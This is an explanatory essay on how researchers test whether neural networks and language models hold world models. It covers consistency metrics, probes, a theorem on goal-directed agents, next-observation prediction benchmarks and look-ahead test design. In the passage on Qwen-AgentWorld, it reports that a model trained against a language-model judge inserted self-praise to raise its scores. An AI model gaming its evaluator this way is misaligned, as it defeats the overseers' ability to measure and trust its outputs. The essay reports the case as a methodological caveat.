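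The detours are better evidence against the shortest-route model than its metric scores. A network trained only on shortest routes will tend to give little probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, because its outputs reflect both which turns are possible and which a driver would want to take. The metrics count that low probability as a failure to accept the turn. After a detour, however, the model only had to produce one legal route to the destination, and it usually failed.

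### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello networks whose internal records of the board earlier researchers had probed. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When they replaced one in ten of each network's moves with a random legal move, the championship network completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the random-games network. The state-representation and output-consistency criteria therefore give the same result for the network trained on random games.

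They also gave general language models a puzzle about three people and three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements. The models could reason in writing before saying whether a statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. It often accepted a statement after one description of a situation and rejected it after an equivalent description. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores may not apply to models of late 2026, since a current reasoning model could list all six possible arrangements.

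### Learning a new task from a few examples

A model's outputs on its original task may not show what it would do on a different one, so in 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave their Othello networks small new tasks and checked whether the answers depended on the board position. They call this test an inductive-bias probe, because an inductive bias is what a learner assumes when its data don't determine the answer.

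They also applied it to what was essentially a row of five rooms, with an extra action for staying put. A transformer trained on random walks there always predicted a legal move. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating walks to the same room alike and 0.68 for telling different rooms apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory at each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

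Despite its poor scores on this test, the Othello transformer benefited from its earlier training. When the researchers trained it to predict which colour had more discs, it was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for a network trained from scratch. A network with a weak bias towards the state can therefore still have learned something that transfers.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance: F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used a program that searches for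 a formula to fit the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when it worked from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

Three general-purpose models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly on a small version of this task. They received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, but were not told that the force values were forces.

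Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the orbit model's data was encoded. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered only 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, which makes distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors did not build up. When the network's input was limited to the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the planet's ellipse reached 0.998,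 and the network predicted better than the one limited to two positions.

The network apparently continued an ellipse, as Kepler did, without needing Newton's forces. Both methods predict the same orbit as long as nothing disturbs the planet. But Liu and colleagues used probes, which show what information a network contains. They did not repeat the 2025 test of which assumptions shape how a network learns a new task, and a network could pass one test and fail the other.

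### When hidden states and outputs disagree

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) applied both views to the same models in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They further trained Gemma 2, a general 9-billion-parameter language model, on written plans for two artificial worlds. In Blocksworld, an arm picks up and stacks blocks one at a time. In a simplified Logistics world, planes carry packages between cities.

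The researchers stopped each finished plan at a random point and listed every action that the model might have taken next, both valid and invalid. A linear probe on the middle and upper layers separated the valid actions from the invalid ones almost perfectly, whichever kind of plan the model had learned from. The researchers then checked whether the model's own probabilities ranked every valid action above every invalid one. Here the training plans made a large difference, as these figures for Blocksworld show:

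| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Valid actions all ranked above invalid | Goals reached, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 99% | 36% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The model trained on optimal plans contained the information about which actions were valid, but its probabilities did not reflect it. It gave nearly all the probability to the action it chose, so how it ranked the others had little effect on its training. The model appears to lack a world model when judged by its outputs, but to have at least part of one when judged by the probe.

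Neither result is conclusive. Emami and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether the plans changed, so they have not shown that the model uses the information. Validity is also only one consequence of the state. Probes for the state itself could detect whether the arm was empty, but were much less accurate about which block stood on which. The other result relies on how the model ranks actions it would almost never choose, which is little evidence of how it arrives at the action it does choose.

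A similar disagreement appears in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and let them play against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal ones. One opponent chose moves to make a probe misread the board as badly as possible from the model's hidden states. In the models with the most training data, more than 80 per cent of the illegal moves that followed were illegal even on the board that the probe read.

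Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board record has little causal connection with the moves. They also found that changes to the last layer that would improve the probe's reading were nearly unrelated to changes that would improve the next move. But they probed only that layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a choice of move. The Othello experiments tested cause more directly, though in a different game. They edited the record across several layers, and the moves changed.

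### Random and purposeful training data

In both the taxi and the Othello experiments, models trained on random sequences did better than models trained on purposeful ones. Drivers and champions avoid most of what the rules allow, so their records contain few bad but legal moves. Random sequences include these moves and also reach the same state by many different routes, which gives a model more chances to learn that the routes are equivalent.

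The comparison was not entirely fair, since the random-walk taxi model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-route model on 120 million. But size alone cannot explain the gap, because the noisy-route model had the lowest compression score of the three, despite having 1.7 billion training tokens and as many parameters as the random-walk model.

Emami and colleagues used equal numbers of plans, and their results show that random data can also leave gaps. Their ordinary random walks were at most five moves long and often returned to an earlier state, so they rarely got far from the start. The model trained on these walks reached no goals when tested with six blocks, one more than in training, even though 72 per cent of its plans contained only valid actions. Preventing the walks from revisiting states made them reach more states and raised the success rate to 53 per cent. It also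 lowered the model's ranking score, because the training plans now left out legal actions that led back to earlier states.

The chess results further complicate the preference for random data. After familiar openings, the strongest opponent provoked an illegal move less than 40 per cent of the time from a model trained on 16 million human games, and 97 per cent of the time from a model trained with the same objective on 10 million random games. But when play began with 60 random legal moves, the rate for the model trained on human games rose to 86 per cent. Its apparent reliability depended on staying near positions that people reach. Random data therefore do not guarantee good coverage, which has to be judged against the situations in which a model will be used.

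### Rare errors, cut-offs and unknown rules

The compression metric is strict, because a single rejected turn reduces a pair's score to 0. In the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the model accepted every turn of them after an equivalent route. If each continuation has 40 turns and the model wrongly rejects one turn in a thousand, independently, it will pass all 1,200 checks only about 30 per cent of the time. A low score can therefore come from a badly wrong map or from a good one with rare errors. The reconstructed maps and the detours help to distinguish these cases.

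The results also depend on the cut-off for acceptance. For the random-walk taxi model, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression precision from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, while distinction recall remained at 0.97. At that cut-off the model looks fairly consistent. At 0.000001, compression precision reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11, because the model accepted nearly every continuation. The shortest-route model did badly on distinction at every cut-off, so the evidence that it is inconsistent is stronger.

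*Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (Laufer and Kleinberg, 2025) replaces the all-or-nothing comparison with a graded one, so small deviations have small effects. A model matches an automaton if its probabilities differ by at most a chosen amount ε after histories that lead to the same state, and by at least another amount δ on continuations that should separate two states.

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cut-off by looking only at the move the model makes. They require soundness, meaning that the model's move is legal after every legal history. They cite an older theoretical result that no learner can be sure of recovering a language exactly from examples alone, even when a finite automaton describes it, whereas soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions. None of their 24 models was sound, although those with the most training data made legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 per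 cent of ordinary test positions. Soundness is weaker than full consistency, so the faulty model of the three rooms would pass because it never makes an illegal move.

Most topics people discuss with a chatbot have no list of states and no rule for which continuations are legal. Testing soundness requires only a way to recognise legal continuations, so it works for worlds too complex for a finite automaton, but not for ordinary conversation. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) applies part of the idea to conversation by treating what a user wants as the hidden state. Two prompts that express the same intent should lead to equivalent responses, and an external evaluator judges whether they do. Because the evaluator replaces the automaton, an inconsistent score may reflect the evaluator's errors as well as the model's.

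## Third view: a world model predicts what actions will do

A model can accept exactly the right continuations without representing how likely an action is to work. Suppose the door between rooms B and C jams one time in five. R is a legal move in B whether or not the door ever jams, so a list of legal moves doesn't include this information. To meet the action-effect criterion, a model must also represent the 0.8 probability that R works.

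The criterion comes from reinforcement learning, where world models usually predict rewards too. Richens and colleagues leave out rewards and define a world model as any approximation P̂(s′ | s, a) that differs from the true probability P(s′ | s, a) by no more than a known amount. One-step predictions are enough, because chaining them gives the probability of a longer sequence.

Richens and colleagues also prove that any agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals reliably enough has such a model, whatever its design or training. They present this as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

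### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic.

In the theorem, n is the goal depth, which is the number of ordered sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

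The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If no agent could reach a certain goal more than 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54 per cent of the time. An optimal agent has δ = 0, while δ = 1 requires nothing at all. The theorem says that if an agent keeps to a failure rate of δ on all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

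√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5), the limits are:

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 451 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

An error limit of 0.75 is uninformative, because always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. By depth 51, the limit is informative. The right-hand column shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

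Rare outcomes are an exception. For P = 0.01, depth 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.02, which is twice the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals and still know nothing about a transition that happens one time in a hundred.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities, and it needs only the policy. Take a traveller in room B, with the door that lets R through with probability 0.8. The experimenter sets a goal with two alternatives, and the traveller's first move commits it to one of them:

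- move R first, then make ten tries at going from B to C, of which at most k succeed;
- move L first, then make ten tries at going from B to C, of which more than k succeed.

The traveller can always get back to B for another try, so the number of successes depends only on the door. An optimal traveller works out which alternative is more likely and moves accordingly. The experimenter repeats the question for different values of k:

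| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | L |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | L |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | R |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | R |

The choice switches between k = 7 and k = 8. The published algorithm takes the first k at which the agent prefers "at most k", subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries, which gives 7.5/10 = 0.75. The proof of the general error limit omits the subtraction, which gives 0.8. Both estimates are within the limit, which is 0.13 in this case. Ten tries give only a coarse estimate, and more tries would narrow it. Each try adds two sub-goals (choose R in B, then land in C or fail to) and the first move adds one, so ten tries already require a goal depth of 21.

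An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k. With δ = 0.5, the traveller could still choose L at k = 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, so the switch might come one step later. It could not choose R at k = 7, because 0.32 is less than half of 0.68. With δ = 0.1, neither mistake is possible.

The experimenter needs to observe only the first move, not the ten tries. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. The proof uses only a small family of goals like these, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal.

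Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the procedure still worked. The agents had been built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. Because the procedure did not have access to that model, the experiment is a fair test of the extraction method, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model acquires one.

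### Why one step is not enough

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be met at the next step. If such a traveller is in B and its goal is to be in C after one move, it chooses R, because L never leads there. It would choose R whether the door worked 99 times in 100 or once in 100.

The general proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an agent's choices don't rule out any value between 0 and 1. One-step goals only make an agent compare actions with each other. The goals with ten tries make it compare the effect of one action with a number, so its behaviour reveals the number.

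"Myopic" here describes the goals an agent can reach, so a language model is not exempt merely because it produces one token at a time. A chatbot that completes a task of thirty commands has reached a distant goal, even though it wrote the commands token by token.

### Randomness and hidden states

Language models usually choose at random among likely tokens, and they rarely see the full state of their environment. The original theorem doesn't cover either condition, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

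For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but the experimenter could learn nothing from its choices. Below that threshold, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the more probable first move changes. The guarantee is weaker than before, with a largest error of 0.19 instead of 0.11 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51.

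Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that don't randomise. Each goal gives the agent a choice of only two sequences, such as "one failure" or "r successes in a row". With the jamming door, an optimal traveller prefers seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) to one failure (0.20), but prefers one failure to eight successes in a row (0.17). From those two choices, we can infer that the door's probability of success is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

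Oddly, the extension to hidden states applies even if all states look the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded traveller could pick the better alternative with its first move and then wander at random. Because the goal has no deadline, the traveller will sooner or later have tried the door ten times, and it may succeed without ever finding out. It needs to know the door's probability only to make the first choice. As Cifuentes points out, the result depends on goals that refer to the true rooms. If goals referred only to what the traveller observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof. Real tasks tend to have deadlines and to depend on what a user or program can observe, so the extension covers less of a chatbot's work than its title suggests.

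### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not require the agent to store its model separately or consult it. As with tic-tac-toe, someone could compile a table of correct moves, here the first move for every two-way goal. The procedure would recover the transition function from this table, although the table computes nothing and does not contain the number 0.8. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

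The procedure can also miss a model that exists. An agent might have an exact model of how the door behaves but plan so badly that its choices don't show it. A probe of the agent's hidden states could still find the model. The transition function also doesn't answer every question about causes. If two quantities always change together, it gives the probability of the joint change but doesn't show which one causes the other to change.

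The theorem implies that a language model must encode how an environment responds to actions if it reaches long goals there at a good rate. It takes experiments to find out whether a particular model reaches such goals, and success on a single impressive task is not enough, because the theorem applies only to models that succeed on a whole family of goals.

### The case that language models only imitate

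Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two prominent critics of language models, use "world model" in this predictive sense and deny that language models have one.

LeCun's objection concerns what the models learn from. In his 2022 design for an autonomous machine, as *World Models* summarises it, a world model fills in what the agent cannot perceive about the present and predicts the plausible futures that would follow from imagined sequences of actions. Language models work with text tokens, which are discrete and carry little information compared with the continuous physical world. A model may have read thousands of accounts of glasses falling off tables and know that "it broke" is the likely next phrase, but this gives it no means of working out where the pieces land. The survey connects the point with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines have found chess easier than the physical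 skills of animals. LeCun's proposed alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of generating it in full. (He also argues that errors accumulate in long outputs, which is a separate claim about the length of plans.)

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that a system does not gain a model of the world just by mimicking people who have one. The two kinds of prediction differ whenever people are wrong. If most writers believed that heavy balls fall faster than light ones, an accurate prediction of their words would be wrong about how the balls fall. Sutton added that an agent learning from experience expects a result, acts, and changes when the actual result surprises it.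 In his view, a deployed language model has no such expectation about the world and does not change when something unexpected happens.

One reply is Zhu's point that text describes the consequences of actions, so learning to continue text can teach a model those consequences, and later training through interaction can strengthen this knowledge. Sutton could answer that these are still people's descriptions. His contrast is weaker for text that no person composed. In a log of a computer session, the tokens after a command are the machine's output, so predicting those tokens means predicting what will happen.

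The theorem provides another reply because it applies regardless of how an agent was trained. If an imitator reaches long goals reliably enough, its policy contains the transition function. The dispute is then about performance rather than principle. The theorem does not support the same conclusion for a model that fails at long goals.

Sutton's point about surprise still stands after both replies, but it concerns something the action-effect criterion does not require. A model with fixed weights can predict consequences accurately as long as the environment stays the same, which the theorem assumes. In a changing world, the model would need some way to update, at least by using the history in its input. LeCun's point about the physical world also stands, because the available tests of language models mostly involve software and text games.

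### Asking language models what happens next

Experimenters can also test the criterion directly by giving a model a situation and an action and asking for the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, traces the standard measure to a 2024 text-game benchmark by Wang and colleagues. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the game's true properties after the action. Strong models of the time did only moderately well when the action changed something. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen on their own, such as water that keeps heating while the player does something else.

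Later models did better, especially with examples or further training. *From Word to World* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SciWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. Its accuracy was 57 per cent without examples and 73 per cent with three. Open models trained directly on records of actions and results reached 98 per cent on SciWorld and 99 per cent on ALFWorld, a game of household tasks. Open-ended environments were harder. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s when models were prompted with examples. On a benchmark of software tools, the trained models scored 49 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented content.

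The gap between prompted and trained models supports part of the critics' case, because the prompted models had not fully learned these environments from general text. But the same kind of network, with the same next-token objective, learns the consequences of actions almost perfectly in a small world when trained on examples of those consequences, so the architecture is not the obstacle.

These scores depend on what counts as a correct prediction. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) criticizes most training for rewarding predicted text that resembles the real text. Getting a door's colour wrong may not matter, but a single wrong word, such as "locked" for "unlocked", can ruin a plan. The paper proposes judging a predicted state by whether an agent would make the same decision after reading it as after reading the real one. This standard fits planning better, but the result depends on the agent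 and its task, since an agent that ignores doors would make the same decision despite either error.

The broadest test so far comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained language models to predict the next observation in seven kinds of software environment, using more than 10 million interaction records. Given the history and the latest action, the model writes out what the computer would return, which can take a lot of inference. In one case, the action was a command to fetch data from a local server and format it. The model reasoned that the server had never started because its software was missing, so the fetch would fail silently, and the formatting program would receive empty input and report a particular error.

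The team checked predictions in two ways. In the main benchmark, another language model compared each prediction with the computer's real response and scored it for accuracy, consistency and style. The largest trained model came first with 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. But the team had also used scores from a language-model judge as a reward in training, and had caught their model inserting self-praise to raise them. They took steps against this, but the second check, with fixed rules, is better evidence. These are its results in per cent correct:

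| Environment | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-397B | Same model after world-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 82.9 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Web search | 67.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Command-line terminal | 68.1 | 51.8 | 62.6 |
| Software engineering | 62.4 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| Android phone | 81.1 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| Web pages | 81.6 | 70.2 | 80.7 |
| Desktop computer | 67.5 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Average | 72.9 | 60.0 | 67.1 |

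GPT-5.4 had no such special training, as far as the team knew, yet it scored highest in every row. This counts against the view that a general-purpose model can only produce what people would say. Training improved the Qwen model everywhere except in web search, where the judge's score rose but accuracy under the rules fell. Search results depend on facts about a changing internet that are not in the session history, so understanding how search engines work is not enough to predict them.

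The averages combine different skills, including following instructions about how the simulated computer should behave, which has little to do with knowing what actions will do. The separate scores for the terminal are more useful. GPT-5.4 was right 89 per cent of the time about commands that should produce an error, but only 54 per cent of the time when the output depended on a change made earlier in the session. The trained Qwen model scored 78 and 51 per cent. Both were much better at predicting the effect of a command on a state they could easily see than at working out the state from a long history.

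The team also tested how general this knowledge is by training a smaller model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions only. Its judged scores rose by 14 points on terminals, 12 each on search and software engineering, and 5 on tool calls. They conclude that the model learned something general about how environments respond. However, the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn about environments that were not in the data. It seems more likely that training drew out knowledge the model already had, or taught it what the judge rewards.

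### Predictions built on predictions

In all the Qwen tests, the model saw the computer's real responses to earlier actions, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next. A planner that compares several actions before taking any of them has no real responses to use, so it must base each prediction on the previous one. If a model predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets twenty steps in a row right only about two times in three.

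*From Word to World* measures this with a consistency ratio. An agent works through a task in the model's simulated environment, and the experimenters then carry out the same actions in the real one. The ratio is the success rate of these transferred actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. If an agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time in the real environment, but actions it chose in simulation succeeded there only 45 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.75. Harmless errors in the simulation don't affect the ratio, as *Beyond State Consistency* recommends, but errors that make a plan fail lower it.

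A transition function gives the next state only for a known present state, so a model that has to guess what is in a database cannot predict what a query will return. This limitation mattered when the Qwen team used their model to train a separate agent. At first, practice with simulated software tools did not help, and the agent's score on a benchmark of real tools slipped from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of databases, and instructions on how to respond. Those instructions included deliberate obstacles for the agent, so the improvement was not due to the better description of the state alone.

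The team also looked for predictions that a model makes unprompted while it works on a task. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict observations, then gave it terminal tasks and compared any forecasts in its written reasoning with what the computer did next. The share of correct forecasts rose from 69.9 per cent before the training to 78.3 per cent afterwards, and the success rate on the tasks rose from 33 to 40 per cent. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model expected that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the routing, so it changed the list of recipients instead and solved the task. The fix was consistent with the forecast, but the team did not alter the forecast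 to test whether the model would then have typed a different command.

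## What a test of look-ahead must control, in games and in abstract puzzles

A model could have found the fix for the mail server by foreseeing how the server would respond, by recalling a similar case from its training text, or by picking up a hint in the error messages. It could find a good move in a game in the same ways. A shortcut such as "take any undefended piece" finds many good moves without considering what happens next. If a move wins a pawn at once and also forces checkmate four moves later, a player who saw only the pawn still gets full marks.

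A finished plan is weak evidence of look-ahead, since someone can follow the exit signs out of a large building without thinking past the next sign. A test of look-ahead therefore needs situations where the move that looks best now leads to a worse outcome than another move would.

### Choosers of known depth

Suppose move X scores 3 points now and at most 1 later, while move Y scores nothing now and 8 later. A player who counts only the next step takes X, because 3 is more than 0, but a player who counts two steps takes Y, because its total is 8 and X's is at most 4.

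These players are reference choosers, simple programs that look a fixed number of steps ahead. If every action has a single outcome, the chooser of depth k rates action a in state s as

V_k(s, a) = r(s, a) + max V_{k−1}(s′, a′), with V₀ = 0,

and takes the action with the highest rating. Here r(s, a) is the immediate payoff, s′ is the state that a leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In a two-player game, the chooser takes the minimum instead on the opponent's turns.

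An experimenter can then look for items on which these choosers make different choices. In the four items below, the only choice is the first move, and the numbers are the payoffs at steps one, two and three.

| Item | X pays | Y pays | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Largest single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 8, 0 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | 3, 1, 9 | 0, 8, 0 | X | Y | X | X |
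| 3 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 9 | X | X | Y | Y |
| 4 | 7, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 5 | X | X | Y | X |

A model that answers Y, X, Y, Y matches only the depth-3 chooser. The fourth item is needed because, as the last column shows, a model could match that chooser on the first three by picking the move with the largest number next to it, without adding anything up. Similarly, a model that always answers X would match the depth-1 chooser and look myopic. Swapping the names of the moves in half the items removes that problem.

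With enough items, the pattern of agreement shows how many steps ahead the model plans. A model that plans two steps ahead will make the same choice as the depth-2 chooser almost every time depths 1 and 2 disagree, and will almost never match the depth-3 chooser when depths 2 and 3 disagree. Matching depth 3 on about 50 per cent of the latter items would indicate something else, such as guessing or a mixture of methods.

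Choices alone cannot establish whether a player looked several steps ahead. A player who looks only one step ahead, but has learned that positions like the one after Y are worth 8, will also take Y. Strong chess players judge many positions this way. Drawing new random payoffs for each item helps, because a player cannot learn in advance what a position is worth if its value changes every time.

### Ruling out guesses

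A model that guesses on 100 two-choice items has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting at least 70 right (the sum of C(100, j)/2¹⁰⁰ for j from 70 to 100). Small tests are much less conclusive, because a guesser gets at least 7 out of 10 right about 17 per cent of the time.

A model that gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right is very unlikely to have guessed them all, but it may not have worked out all 70 answers. If it knew 40 answers and guessed the other 60, it would average 70 correct. The usual correction for guessing is (accuracy − 1/b) / (1 − 1/b), where b is the number of options, so 70 per cent accuracy corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two options and 0.625 with five. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which tests path-finding on star-shaped graphs, rescales accuracy this way because its problems differ in their number of branches.

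### What has to stay the same

Deeper problems usually take longer to describe, so a model may fail on them because it loses track of the description. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the number of rooms and doors in the description the same and changing only d, the number of steps between the first choice and the outcome that determines whether it was right. For example, the coins might be two rooms away in one item and six in another.

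Breadth, the number of options at each step, also needs to stay fixed, because a model can play better without looking further ahead. In four-in-a-row, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) attributes the advantage of the higher-effort models mainly to considering more first moves. Even with fixed breadth, two options at each of six steps make 64 sequences, so a model may fail at depth six because of the number of sequences rather than their length. Including steps with only one legal move separates these causes, because such steps make the sequences longer without adding new ones.

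The unit used to measure depth also matters. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write programs that imitate Atari games, and scored the programs' "K-step lookahead" separately from success in the game. The K steps are 8 or 16 video frames during which the player repeats one action, so the depth is only one decision. Dong and colleagues state that this is not multi-step planning.

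A model can also give a wrong answer because it is mistaken about the current state. For example, it may misread which room it is in and then plan correctly from the wrong room. The experimenter should therefore ask the model separately what the current state is and what each single action would do, then check whether it still fails at look-ahead when it answers those questions correctly.

Finally, the test must specify whether the model may write before it answers and whether it may run programs. The test measures what the network can work out in its hidden states if writing is barred, and the whole process of written reasoning if it is allowed. If the model can run code, it may write a search program that looks twenty steps ahead, so the depth reached is partly due to the program.

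### What games and abstract puzzles each offer

Games have opponents who punish short-sighted moves, engines that play far better than any person, and records of how people play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that games suit the study of general intelligence because people design them as small versions of real activities, and they rebuilt 100 popular phone and computer games for this purpose. The drawback of familiar games is that models have read about them. Whole books cover chess openings, and a model that recites them can appear to look ten plies ahead.

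In an abstract puzzle, the experimenter can set the depth exactly and rename everything. *CubeBench* (2025) uses the Rubik's Cube, for which a computer can calculate how many turns a scrambled cube is from its solution. In one of its settings, GPT-5 stayed highly accurate at depths of one to four turns, while Grok-4 could handle one turn but did much worse at two or more. At depth eight, every model had a pass rate of zero in every setting. These were the best models of 2025, and the figures may not hold for later ones.

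A model may not have to look ahead to a puzzle's full depth, even when that depth is known exactly. In rare cases, the models in *CubeBench* stopped searching and followed the Beginner's Method, a standard procedure that people learn from tutorials. The method solves a cube stage by stage with fixed sequences of turns, so a solver who follows it correctly doesn't need to foresee the result.

Renaming the symbols would make such memories harder to use, but a puzzle about "glorp" and "fenk" looks unlike most of what a language model has read, so the model may fail because it misunderstands the question. A failure on an abstract puzzle is therefore hard to interpret on its own, as is a success in a famous game. One compromise is to keep a familiar game and alter the positions.

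### Chess positions that nobody has played

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The first group contains familiar positions, each of which appears at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, the researchers played 20 random plies from the starting position and discarded any result found in the database. For the third, they scattered a king and up to ten other pieces per side across the board, subject to basic chess rules.

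A strong chess engine measured how much each move gave away, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped this loss at 1,000 and gave the full 1,000 to any illegal move. They tested two recent models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed:

| Model | Measure | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
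| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Three generations of GPT models showed the same decline. When the pieces were scattered and the models used little or no reasoning, none chose better moves than a program that picks legal moves at random, even counting only the models' legal moves.

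Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who had learned how a bishop moves should not forget it when the board looks strange. The figures for Claude need some care, however, because the researchers also counted answers as illegal if their software could not read them. Such answers made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's total and nearly half of its "illegal" moves. The researchers report that the overall pattern held when they scored the moves in a second notation.

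The loss figures are weaker evidence of memorisation. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that calculates ahead, never made an illegal move, but its average loss also ranged from 4 to 54 between groups, a factor of about 14. Positions with scattered pieces are sharper, so a small mistake does more damage, and some of the decline is therefore not due to familiarity.

Allowing GPT-5 a moderate amount of written reasoning reduced its average loss by 77 per cent in familiar positions and 65 per cent with scattered pieces. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of the loss with scattered pieces to the loss in familiar positions grew from about 16 to 25, and infer that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model remembers. But the loss with scattered pieces fell to 299, from about 850 judging by their percentages. That is hard to attribute to memory, since no one has played these positions. It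 seems more likely that the model did some real calculation there, though not reliably. It also wrote about five times as much for these positions as for familiar ones.

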